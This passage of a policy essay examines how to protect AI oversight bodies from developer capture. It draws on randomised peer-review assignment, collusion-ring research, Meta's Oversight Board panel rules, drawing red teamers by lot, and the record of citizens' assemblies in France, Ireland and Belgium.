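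A lower matching score does not necessarily mean worse reviews. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) studied two events that had used the method: a workshop with 95 papers and a cap of 50%, and the 2022 AAAI conference with 8,450 papers and a cap of 52%. Other rules would also have made some of the randomly drawn matches, so the researchers could estimate how those rules would have performed. They found that randomising had reduced reviewers' expertise only slightly, although the reviewers rated their own expertise and some may have overrated it.

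A cap can also leave useful randomness unused. If three reviewers are equally good at three cases, each could have a one-third chance of each case without any loss of expertise. With a cap of one half, the software may split each case between only two of them. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by giving less credit for each further increase in a match's chance, so the software tends to spread the chances more evenly. AAAI has described an assignment method that combines a cap with an adjustment of this kind.

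### What the cap does not stop

The cap limits each person's chance of selection, so a large enough group can get around it. If a case has one reviewer and the cap is one half, two friends of the developer who look like the best experts can be certain that one of them will review it. If the case has three reviewers, six friends could fill all three places.

The cap also doesn't control which assignments occur together. In the example above, suppose each reviewer has made a corrupt deal about her best subject. Each deal has only a 50% chance of success, but all three succeed or fail together because the draw is a single coin toss. Saveski and colleagues point out that the method guarantees nothing about such combinations.

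Jecmen and colleagues proved that limiting the chance that arbitrary pairs of reviewers are assigned the same paper is NP-hard, so no fast method is known for large cases. A simpler, manageable rule is to divide reviewers into groups, such as by employer, and never assign two from the same group to one paper. With random groups of 15, this rule reduced match quality no more than the cap alone did. Like the IETF's limit on committee members from one employer, it misses ties that nobody has declared.

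Reviewers and authors can also tamper with the expertise scores. A reviewer can edit her public list of publications to resemble a paper, and an author can add background passages that match a friendly reviewer's work. In Xing and Brian's simulation, a reviewer had a 0.3% chance of getting a targeted paper without bidding for it, 31% with a dishonest bid, and 86% with a dishonest bid and tampering. Tampering can't raise anyone's chance above the cap, which holds whatever the scores are, but it can raise a poorly matched reviewer's chance up to the cap. An AI oversight body should therefore base its scores on tests and work that it has checked, and give little weight to which cases reviewers say they want.

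### Collusion between strangers

Finding the colluders would be better than only limiting their success, but it is difficult. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, planted rings in two realistic sets of bids. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group flagged by the best detection program overlapped with the real ring by only 31% on average. In one set of bids, colluders who escaped detection were assigned to review up to 30% of one another's papers.

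Those rings were meant to represent people who already knew one another. Xing and Brian's paper, from September 2026, concerns strangers who advertise on social media for partners to exchange bids and good reviews. In theory, such deals should collapse, because once a reviewer has been assigned her partner's paper, writing a dishonest review takes effort, risks punishment, and has no effect on the review she receives. The deals can last only because conferences recur every few months, authors see their own reviews, and the online groups remember who cheated.

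In Xing and Brian's model, partners keep cooperating if

*δ* ≥ (*d* × *π* + *e*)/*b* + *c*/(*ρ* × *b*)

Here *δ* is how much the next round matters compared with this one, *d* the chance of detection, *π* the penalty, *e* the effort of writing a convincing false review, *b* the benefit of receiving one, *c* the loss from using up a bid, and *ρ* the chance that a bid succeeds. Suppose *b* = 10, *dπ* = 1, *e* = 2 and *c* = 1. In the simulation, a cap cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 67% to 31%. Using these rates for *ρ*, the cap raises the required *δ* from 0.45 to 0.62, so fewer partnerships would last.

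The cap also makes it harder for colluders to check on each other. If a partner doesn't get the paper, she may have been unlucky or may never have bid. Without a cap, colluders could drop a partner after three to five failures in a row, which would deter cheating and rarely punish a loyal partner. With the cap, they would have to wait for seven failures to keep the risk of dropping a loyal partner below about 10%, but waiting for more than five would make cheating worthwhile. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the cap.

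Xing and Brian are pessimistic about detecting collusion. On their scale, a detector that catches every colluder and accuses nobody else scores 1, and none of the four types they tested scored above 0.322. By contrast, *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), published a month earlier, proposes testing a suspected group by how outcomes change at the margin, and reports that this seems to find even subtle rings. Both papers could be right, since a group that hides its bids well may still leave traces in the outcomes. Xing and Brian recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Because conferences don't release the real data, their figures come from simulations with guessed penalties and benefits. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

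The NeurIPS program chairs have already relied less on bidding because of collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts, as they explain in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

The results apply only partly to AI oversight. A developer that pays a reviewer to seek out its cases can't tell whether she tried, so a cap would make such a deal less attractive. But once she has a case, the developer can read her report and pay her only if it is lenient.

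### How Meta's Oversight Board forms its panels

Under its June 2025 bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta's Oversight Board assigns standard cases to panels at random, "subject to availability and eligibility". A committee of members chooses the cases, and the board's staff assign each one to a panel of five, at least one of whom must come from the region that the content mainly affects. The board doesn't publish the panel members' names, which makes them harder to approach.

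Requiring a panel member from the affected region makes the draw more predictable, as requiring expertise would. Suppose a board has 21 members, three from each of seven regions, and draws one member from the affected region before filling the other four seats from the remaining members. Each member from that region has a 47% chance of a seat, compared with 20% for anyone else. If the region had only one member, that member would sit on every panel about the region.

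Meta has some influence over how the Oversight Board's panels are formed. According to the board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), which is not legally binding, a case management tool that Meta created forms the panels. The bylaws make Meta responsible for maintaining the tool, and the clause on random assignment does not explain how anyone could check a draw. As with Poland's lottery for judges, publishing the seed and the list of eligible members would help, though the board would have to publish them after the decision to keep the panel's membership secret.

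Urgent cases get less protection. Meta can ask for a faster review, and if the co-chairs agree, the rulebook lets them choose the panel, using a sitting panel where possible. The panel then decides without a vote of the full board. In standard cases, the full board reviews the draft decision, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. This vote is a useful check on a captured panel, but a captured majority could also use it to replace honest panelists.

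These documents show no sign that Meta has steered a case to particular members. The arrangements would matter more if the board reviewed AI systems, because Meta develops them itself. Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported in May that the board had sought to work with AI companies but that Meta had not moved forward with the idea.

### Drawing a red team

A laboratory or government institute could assign red teamers in much the same way. It would accredit a pool, score each person's knowledge of each subject, set a cap, and draw the team after the developer had submitted its model. The developer could object to a tester only for reasons published in advance.

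Random assignment should work better for red teams than for voting panels, because one honest tester can be enough to expose a fault. If four testers are drawn from the example pool of 120, the chance that all four side with the developer is 0.7%, compared with a 9% chance of a developer majority on the example board. But this advantage depends on each tester reporting separately, because a team leader who sides with the developer can leave a finding out of a joint report.

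It also depends on more than one tester understanding the subject. Suppose only six people in the pool can test for biological risks, and two of them side with the developer. If a team includes one of the six, chosen at random, there is a 33% chance that this specialist sides with the developer. If it includes two, the chance that both do is only 6.7%.

### When few people are qualified

A cap of *q* requires at least 1/*q* qualified people for each reviewer a case needs. A case that needs two reviewers therefore requires at least four qualified people under a cap of one half and eight under a cap of one quarter. Jecmen and colleagues could not use a cap of 10% at a conference with 24 reviewers, because each paper needed three reviewers and the cap would have required at least 30.

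In biosecurity, very few people may understand both dangerous pathogens and AI models, have the necessary security clearance and not work for a developer. If only four people qualify and a case needs two reviewers, a conflict of interest involving one of them makes it impossible to cap each expert's chance of selection at one half. A developer could create such a conflict by hiring one of the four, or could falsely allege one. NeurIPS warns in its handbook that it may reject papers without review if their authors falsely declare conflicts to influence the assignment. An oversight body could similarly refuse to consider a model until the developer withdrew a false claim.

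The method allows a different cap for each match, so a body could set a high cap in biology and a low one in fields with more experts. It could also set a lower cap for anyone who had recently worked with the developer. Lowering the standard of expertise to meet a uniform cap would be a mistake if the extra reviewers couldn't recognise a serious fault.

Sometimes the choice is between one outstanding expert, whom the developer can identify in advance, and two less able reviewers drawn by lot. Suppose the expert finds 90% of serious faults and an ordinary reviewer finds 60%, but 30% of ordinary reviewers side with the developer, and anyone who does reports nothing. If one report is enough to expose a fault and the two reviewers miss faults independently, the chances of exposing a serious fault are as follows.

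| Who reviews | Expert certainly honest | 25% chance that she is captured | 50% chance that she is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert alone | 90% | 68% | 45% |
| Two reviewers drawn by lot | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| The expert and one drawn reviewer | 94% | 81% | 68% |

The expert alone does better than two drawn reviewers if her chance of being captured is below about 26%. That chance may be higher than an ordinary reviewer's, because the developer knows whom to try to win over. Pairing her with one drawn reviewer does better than drawing two, with no more people, unless she is more likely than not to be captured.

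The pair would lose much of this advantage if the drawn reviewer deferred to the famous expert, or if both had to agree before reporting a fault. Each should therefore submit written findings before seeing the other's, and the oversight body should investigate any serious fault that either reports.

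## Protecting a body after its members are drawn

Drawing lots protects a body only until its members take their seats. After that, someone has to word the question, choose the experts, write the briefings, manage the staff, pay the bills and decide what happens to the result. A developer that failed to get its supporters onto a panel can try to influence any of these tasks. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from national citizens' assemblies, because researchers and journalists have watched several closely.

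### The French climate convention

In 2019 France's prime minister asked 150 citizens chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 40% below their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Their convention took nine months and cost €6.7 million. The prime minister chose the two chairs of its governance committee, and the chairs appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, businesses and universities. The committee set the agenda, invited the speakers, and appointed 19 technical and six legal advisers. Two of the citizens also sat on the committee, in seats that rotated between sessions.

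In *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), thirty researchers who observed the convention describe a good deal of steering. The committee divided members into groups on housing, transport, food, consumption and work, which left energy supply, including nuclear power, largely off the agenda. It did not always explain why it had invited a speaker, and did not act on several requests from members for speakers of their own. Experts took turns to speak but had no chance to challenge one another's evidence. Some advisers pushed for measures they liked, and one of the chairs spoke as an expert.

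Members learned the voting rules only a few hours before the final votes. They had to accept or reject their proposals in 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each, and they approved 43. Giraudet and colleagues think voting by block raised approval rates, and a sponsor could exploit this. Suppose one block contains an audit rule that all nine members of the example board want and an exemption for one developer that only three want. The other six will vote for the exemption if they care enough about the audit rule.

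The members also resisted the organisers. The organisers had planned a debate about France's carbon tax, because a proposed increase in it had helped to set off the Yellow Vest protests of 2018. During the second session a few members angrily interrupted the economists discussing the tax, and the debate never resumed. Other members objected to a special group on issues that cut across the five themes, until the committee closed it. At the end, some organisers encouraged members to put their measures to a referendum, but 60–80% of members voted against a referendum on the technical proposals.

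The carbon tax protest suggested that members were independent of the organisers, but it also let a few loud members change the agenda for everybody. In a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 members had supported a higher carbon tax. A developer with three or four supporters on a panel could use the same tactic against a question it disliked, so the rules should require a panel to vote before dropping any subject from its agenda.

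Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering was considerable but left the members free to choose. They describe the convention in detail, but had no differently run convention to compare it with. Only about 65 of the 159 participants answered the last survey, and 92% of those named outside experts among the main sources of their opinions.

Organised groups seem to have reached the members more easily than the general public did. The members hardly used the 3,400 or so contributions that people sent through the official website, but they occasionally mentioned proposals that well-known organisations had published independently.

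### Who writes the ballot paper

The Irish Citizens' Assembly voted on abortion in 2017, the year before it had to remove seven wrongly recruited members. Its chair and staff collected members' suggestions and drafted the ballot papers with a group of legal and medical experts. In the assembly's *Transcript of Final Weekend*, the chair says this took perhaps 15 hours.

The members then changed the drafts. According to The Journal, they had the third ballot refer to "the rights of the pregnant woman". The Irish Examiner's *Citizens' Assembly add 'socio-economic reason'* reported that they raised the number of possible grounds for abortion from eight in the final draft to 13, including socio-economic reasons. The number of choices on the ballot paper grew from 40 to 65, and the session ran two hours over. The Irish Times reported that all 13 grounds passed by wide margins. If the members had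 been unable to amend the draft, they could not have approved a ground that most of them supported.

A later Irish assembly of 100 members met in 2023 to consider drug policy. The justice department, the police and medical experts all expressed reservations about even limited decriminalisation. The members nevertheless recommended decriminalising possession for personal use, according to The Irish Times (2024), although some campaigners argue that the recommendation falls short of decriminalisation. The chair also came from a powerful institution, having formerly headed Ireland's health service.

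Some members still felt that the organisers had managed them. Before the final votes, one described a "managed Assembly with a predecided outcome", KFM Radio reported. A motion to legalise cannabis then failed by 38 votes to 39. *Citizens' assembly wants to improve Irish drug policy* reports that some members said they had not understood what they were voting for, and one told Hot Press that the organisers would not let members discuss a second vote. A few complaints don't prove that anyone steered the result, but with a margin of one, a single member who misread the ballot paper could have decided it. A practice vote the day before would reveal such confusion with very little effort.

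### The Belgian panel on AI

From February to April 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot met for three weekends to discuss AI. The foreign ministry organised the panel at public expense as part of Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, and hired consultancies to help run it. The organisers asked members what they thought of AI's further development in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years.

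Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, are much more critical of the panel than Giraudet and colleagues are of the French convention. "Citizenwashing" is their term for using citizens to make an existing policy look democratic. Petit and Oleart, who attended every weekend, object that the questions took the development of AI for granted. The 40 or more experts came mostly from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a member asked why a discussion of military AI had left out Israel's use of it, a moderator cut the question short.

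The organisers also changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" what they saw as the members' overly negative view of AI. This seems the most serious of the faults. Sponsors who can replace speakers after hearing the members' first opinions can keep doing so until the opinions suit them, much as a dishonest organiser can repeat a draw. A body could prevent this by publishing its list of speakers before the first meeting and letting only the members add to it.

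It is less clear that the steering determined the result. The panel's final texts favoured private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships, which Petit and Oleart regard as the industry's agenda, but the 60 Belgians on the panel might have wanted those things anyway. Members also raised AI's effect on the environment and the danger of deepfakes, neither of which EU policy sufficiently addresses, according to a friendly account from Press Club Brussels.

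The panel's effect on policy is hard to trace because officials had no definite proposals to accept or refuse. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, one of the consultancies, reports that the members produced a vision of what is desirable rather than a list of recommendations, and that European institutions received the conclusions.

Missions Publiques also helped run the French convention and a 2023 EU panel on virtual worlds. It had earlier lobbied the European Commission to hold a panel on technology. Petit and Oleart report that the organisers showed members a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without presenting any opposing view. They don't accuse the firm of taking orders. But a contractor that hopes to run the next panel has a reason to please the sponsor, as the auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the factories.

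### Forums that AI companies sponsor

Meta has run several "community forums" on its own products. One in October 2023 asked 1,545 people in four countries what principles should guide AI chatbots, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Meta chose the subject, and the Stanford lab helped run the forum as a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers a survey before and after discussing the subject in small groups. Participants in every country rated the event at least eight out of ten.

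Meta's October 2024 forum considered AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), one of the forum's questions was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" A participant who thought agents shouldn't be proactive would have found this hard to answer.

The sampling is good, and Stanford publishes the results, so Meta can't easily hide an unwelcome answer. But Meta decides what to do with the results, which makes the forums serious opinion research rather than oversight. Meta says its teams use the findings to inform decisions about products and policy, which is too general for outsiders to check. After the 2023 forum, a company representative told Democracy Technologies that Meta was still working out how to use such public input.

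OpenAI's 2023 programme gave the public even less control over the company, because paying teams to try out consultation methods did not commit it to act on the answers. OpenAI also held a discussion with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, after a survey of a representative sample of a thousand people. Audrey Tang's impression, in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, was that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust its models for everyone in private. It is unclear what OpenAI changed as a result.

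Stilgoe's *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* describes how Anthropic worked with the same nonprofit to ask 1,000 Americans to vote on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic". Participants could add their own statements, which gave them more control over the agenda than a fixed list of questions would have.

### Newer assemblies without a company sponsor

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals from 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland, who met in November 2025. The Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Having universities organise the assembly keeps developers at a distance, but AI researchers also benefit when the public supports spending on AI.

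The Citizens' Track on AI is a larger project that aims to connect public discussions around the world with the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance. It began in Geneva in July 2026, and Connected by Data (2026) lists 12 co-organisers of the launch, including universities, research institutes and campaign groups but no AI developer. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (Davies, 2026) describes three planned formats: short conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. Anyone may attend the short conversations, which makes them cheap to hold, but a developer could fill the room with its employees, so their results should not count as the view of a representative group. The project is too new for anyone to judge its effect on policy.

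The Taiwanese assembly on scam advertisements had the clearest result of these exercises, because the legislature turned the assembly's proposals into law. The government had asked about a specific harm it had the power to reduce. None of the company forums had both a definite question and a sponsor bound to act on the answer.

### Money, witnesses and agenda

A sponsor can also end a series of assemblies by not calling another. Swissinfo reports that Ireland, long regarded as a pioneer, has no active assembly, and that Germany's federal government abolished its citizen participation unit in 2025. An AI oversight body would be safer if the law fixed its budget for several years. Developers could pay for it through a compulsory levy, as long as they had no control over the fund. The closest thing to a test of this arrangement is the central fund that paid auditors in Gujarat, but it was only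 one of four changes made there.

The money for staff needs as much protection as the members' pay. French members received €1,462 each for the whole convention, not counting childcare and lost income. These payments made up about 3% of the total cost, and much of the rest went to logistics and professional facilitators. A firm that depends on such contracts has more to lose than the members do if it displeases the government.

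Letting opposed parties choose the witnesses would address several of the faults observers found in France and Belgium. The developer and its critics could each name half of the witnesses and question the other side's, as the two advocates would in Bagg's oversight juries. The French and Belgian cases don't show how well this remedy works, though. Opponents may also agree to leave something out. A developer and a rival company, for instance, might both avoid mentioning a danger their models share. The members therefore need the right to call some witnesses themselves.

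Organisers could also use random selection to check whether staff or experts are steering members. They could divide 100 members at random into two panels of 50, each with its own staff and experts, and compare the panels' votes. If 62% of one panel and 38% of the other supported a ban, the briefings might well explain the difference, since chance alone produces a gap of more than 20 percentage points only about once in 20 times. But members of a panel influence one another, so the two panels might vote differently even without steering. Running two panels also costs more, and the comparison can't detect a bias that both sets of experts share.

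A separate body drawn by lot could set the agenda, as the Council of 500 did in Athens. A developer would then have to influence two groups, and the people who chose the agenda items would not vote on them. The agenda-setting body would also need short terms and open records, since the Athenian Council faced complaints of favouritism too.

A simpler method is to let members add topics. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which sat from 2012 to 2014, had this power (Doyle and Walsh 2020, *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*). It took up economic and social rights, such as housing and health care, and 85% of its members voted to strengthen them in the constitution. The power to add topics got a neglected subject a hearing, but it did not oblige anyone to act. The government was sceptical, and no amendment followed.

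### Short terms and permanent staff

Short terms limit how long a developer benefits from winning over a member. They also make members more dependent on the staff, who remain when members leave. Suppose the nine-seat example board takes six months to train each new member and bars members from working for an AI developer during their term and for two years afterwards.

| Term | Share of a term left after training | Longest time a captured member can vote | People barred from industry jobs at any time |
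|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 1 year | 27 |
| 3 years | 83% | 3 years | 15 |
| 6 years | 92% | 6 years | 12 |

With one-year terms, the board would bar more than a fifth of the pool of 120 from working for developers at any one time, and many specialists might refuse to join the pool. Lengthening terms from one year to three brings most of the gain in experience. Three-year terms, with three seats changing each year, therefore seem a reasonable compromise for a specialist board. Six of its members would start each year having already served for at least a year.

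Citizens' panels are different because the public is a far larger pool. Members of the French panel were defying the organisers by their second session, and members of the Irish panel rewrote ballot papers after spending five weekends on abortion. Refusing a bad question seems to take much less experience than judging a technical answer. Both panels still relied on professionals to draft their proposals, so short-lived panels need the most protection from their staff.

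If a developer can't influence nine members who change regularly, the obvious person to approach is the official who writes their briefings for ten years. A board can reduce its dependence on staff by hiring and dismissing its own chief of staff, giving senior staff fixed terms, and barring them from industry jobs for as long as members are barred. It should also require staff to record which options they removed from a draft and why.

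### Contacts and later jobs

The organisers in France encouraged members to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions. From the sixth session they kept the drafting confidential to prevent outsiders from influencing the text. It is unclear how much the earlier meetings changed members' minds.

A contact register would list every meeting or message between a member and an interested company. Members and companies should file separately, so that a meeting reported by only one side can be questioned. The board could check whether members changed their votes after private meetings, though with nine members this would rarely prove anything. Registers work best on lobbyists willing to obey the rules, and do little about a talk between old colleagues at a conference. The case for using them here rests more on reasoning than on evidence that they work.

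Bans on later employment address promises of future jobs, which selection by lot can't prevent. France provides some evidence that members drawn by lot acquire ambitions. At least six of the 159 participants joined leading political parties and ran for office, and some won. This isn't corrupt, but it weakens the assumption that people chosen by lot return to private life afterwards. A ban on working for AI developers would not have stopped these six, and a ban on standing for election would be hard to justify.

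The ban should cover consulting, research grants and shares as well as salaries, since a developer can reward a former member with any of them. It should also apply to the developer's main investors and suppliers.

### A duty to answer recommendations

Irish governments had to respond formally to the recommendations of both the Constitutional Convention and the Citizens' Assembly that followed it. Doyle and Walsh count 28 recommendations for constitutional change. Three became amendments, on same-sex marriage, blasphemy and abortion. Eight had received no response by 2020. Seven of those eight came from the Assembly, whose only other recommendation among the 28 concerned abortion.

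In all three successful cases, campaigners or politicians were already pressing for change. Governments tended to reject or ignore proposals that would have reduced their own power, such as letting citizens call referendums. Doyle and Walsh advised the Assembly, so they had no obvious reason to understate its influence. An AI developer would probably act as these governments did, adopting recommendations that require little of it and delaying the rest.

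France's president made a stronger promise, to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter". He then rejected three of the 149, and the government reworked others into a bill. The government itself estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two-thirds of the required cut in emissions, which the country's High Council on Climate thought too optimistic.

The French members met again in February 2021 to grade the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of the 96 who gave a grade seem to have chosen zero as a protest, whatever the government had done. Without those zeros, the average would still have been only about 4.2. Calling the members back made the government explain itself to people who knew the proposals well, though it did not change the outcome much.

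A duty to answer therefore needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. A recommendation could take effect after 60 days unless the company or regulator rejected it with published reasons. The IETF has a similar rule for filling vacancies when the confirming body doesn't respond. Recommendations would also have to be specific enough for people to tell whether a company has carried them out.

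### Welp's objection

In *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, the political scientist Yanina Welp doubts that better procedures can solve the main problem. She accepts that assembly members become better informed and more willing to listen to opponents, and that their proposals are often more balanced than observers expect. But a group that meets for a few weekends has no party or movement behind it and can't win elections, so it depends on governments, which may take its advice, ignore it or choose the parts they like. She gives the example of Geneva, whose parliament cancelled an assembly planned for 2026 because it lacked a clear mandate.

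Nenad Stojanović, another political scientist, is more hopeful. *Citizens' assemblies are an answer to populism* (2021) describes one of his projects, in which 20 people chosen by lot in Geneva studied government ministers' pensions, which were the subject of a popular initiative. Connecting an assembly to a decision the public can make itself avoids some of the dependence on government that worries Welp.

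Her objection is also weaker for an oversight body than for an assembly meant to renew democracy. A safety board with the legal power to withhold approval from a dangerous model does not need to mobilise millions of people, just as courts and financial auditors do not.

But the Irish record supports her, since recommendations succeeded where organised groups were already campaigning. The OpenAI crisis also supports her, since the board's legal powers did not save it. A board drawn by lot would be at least as isolated, because its members would have no constituency and might never have met. Lawmakers could give it allies that outlast its members' terms by letting consumer groups, unions and professional societies sue when a developer or regulator ignores its decisions.
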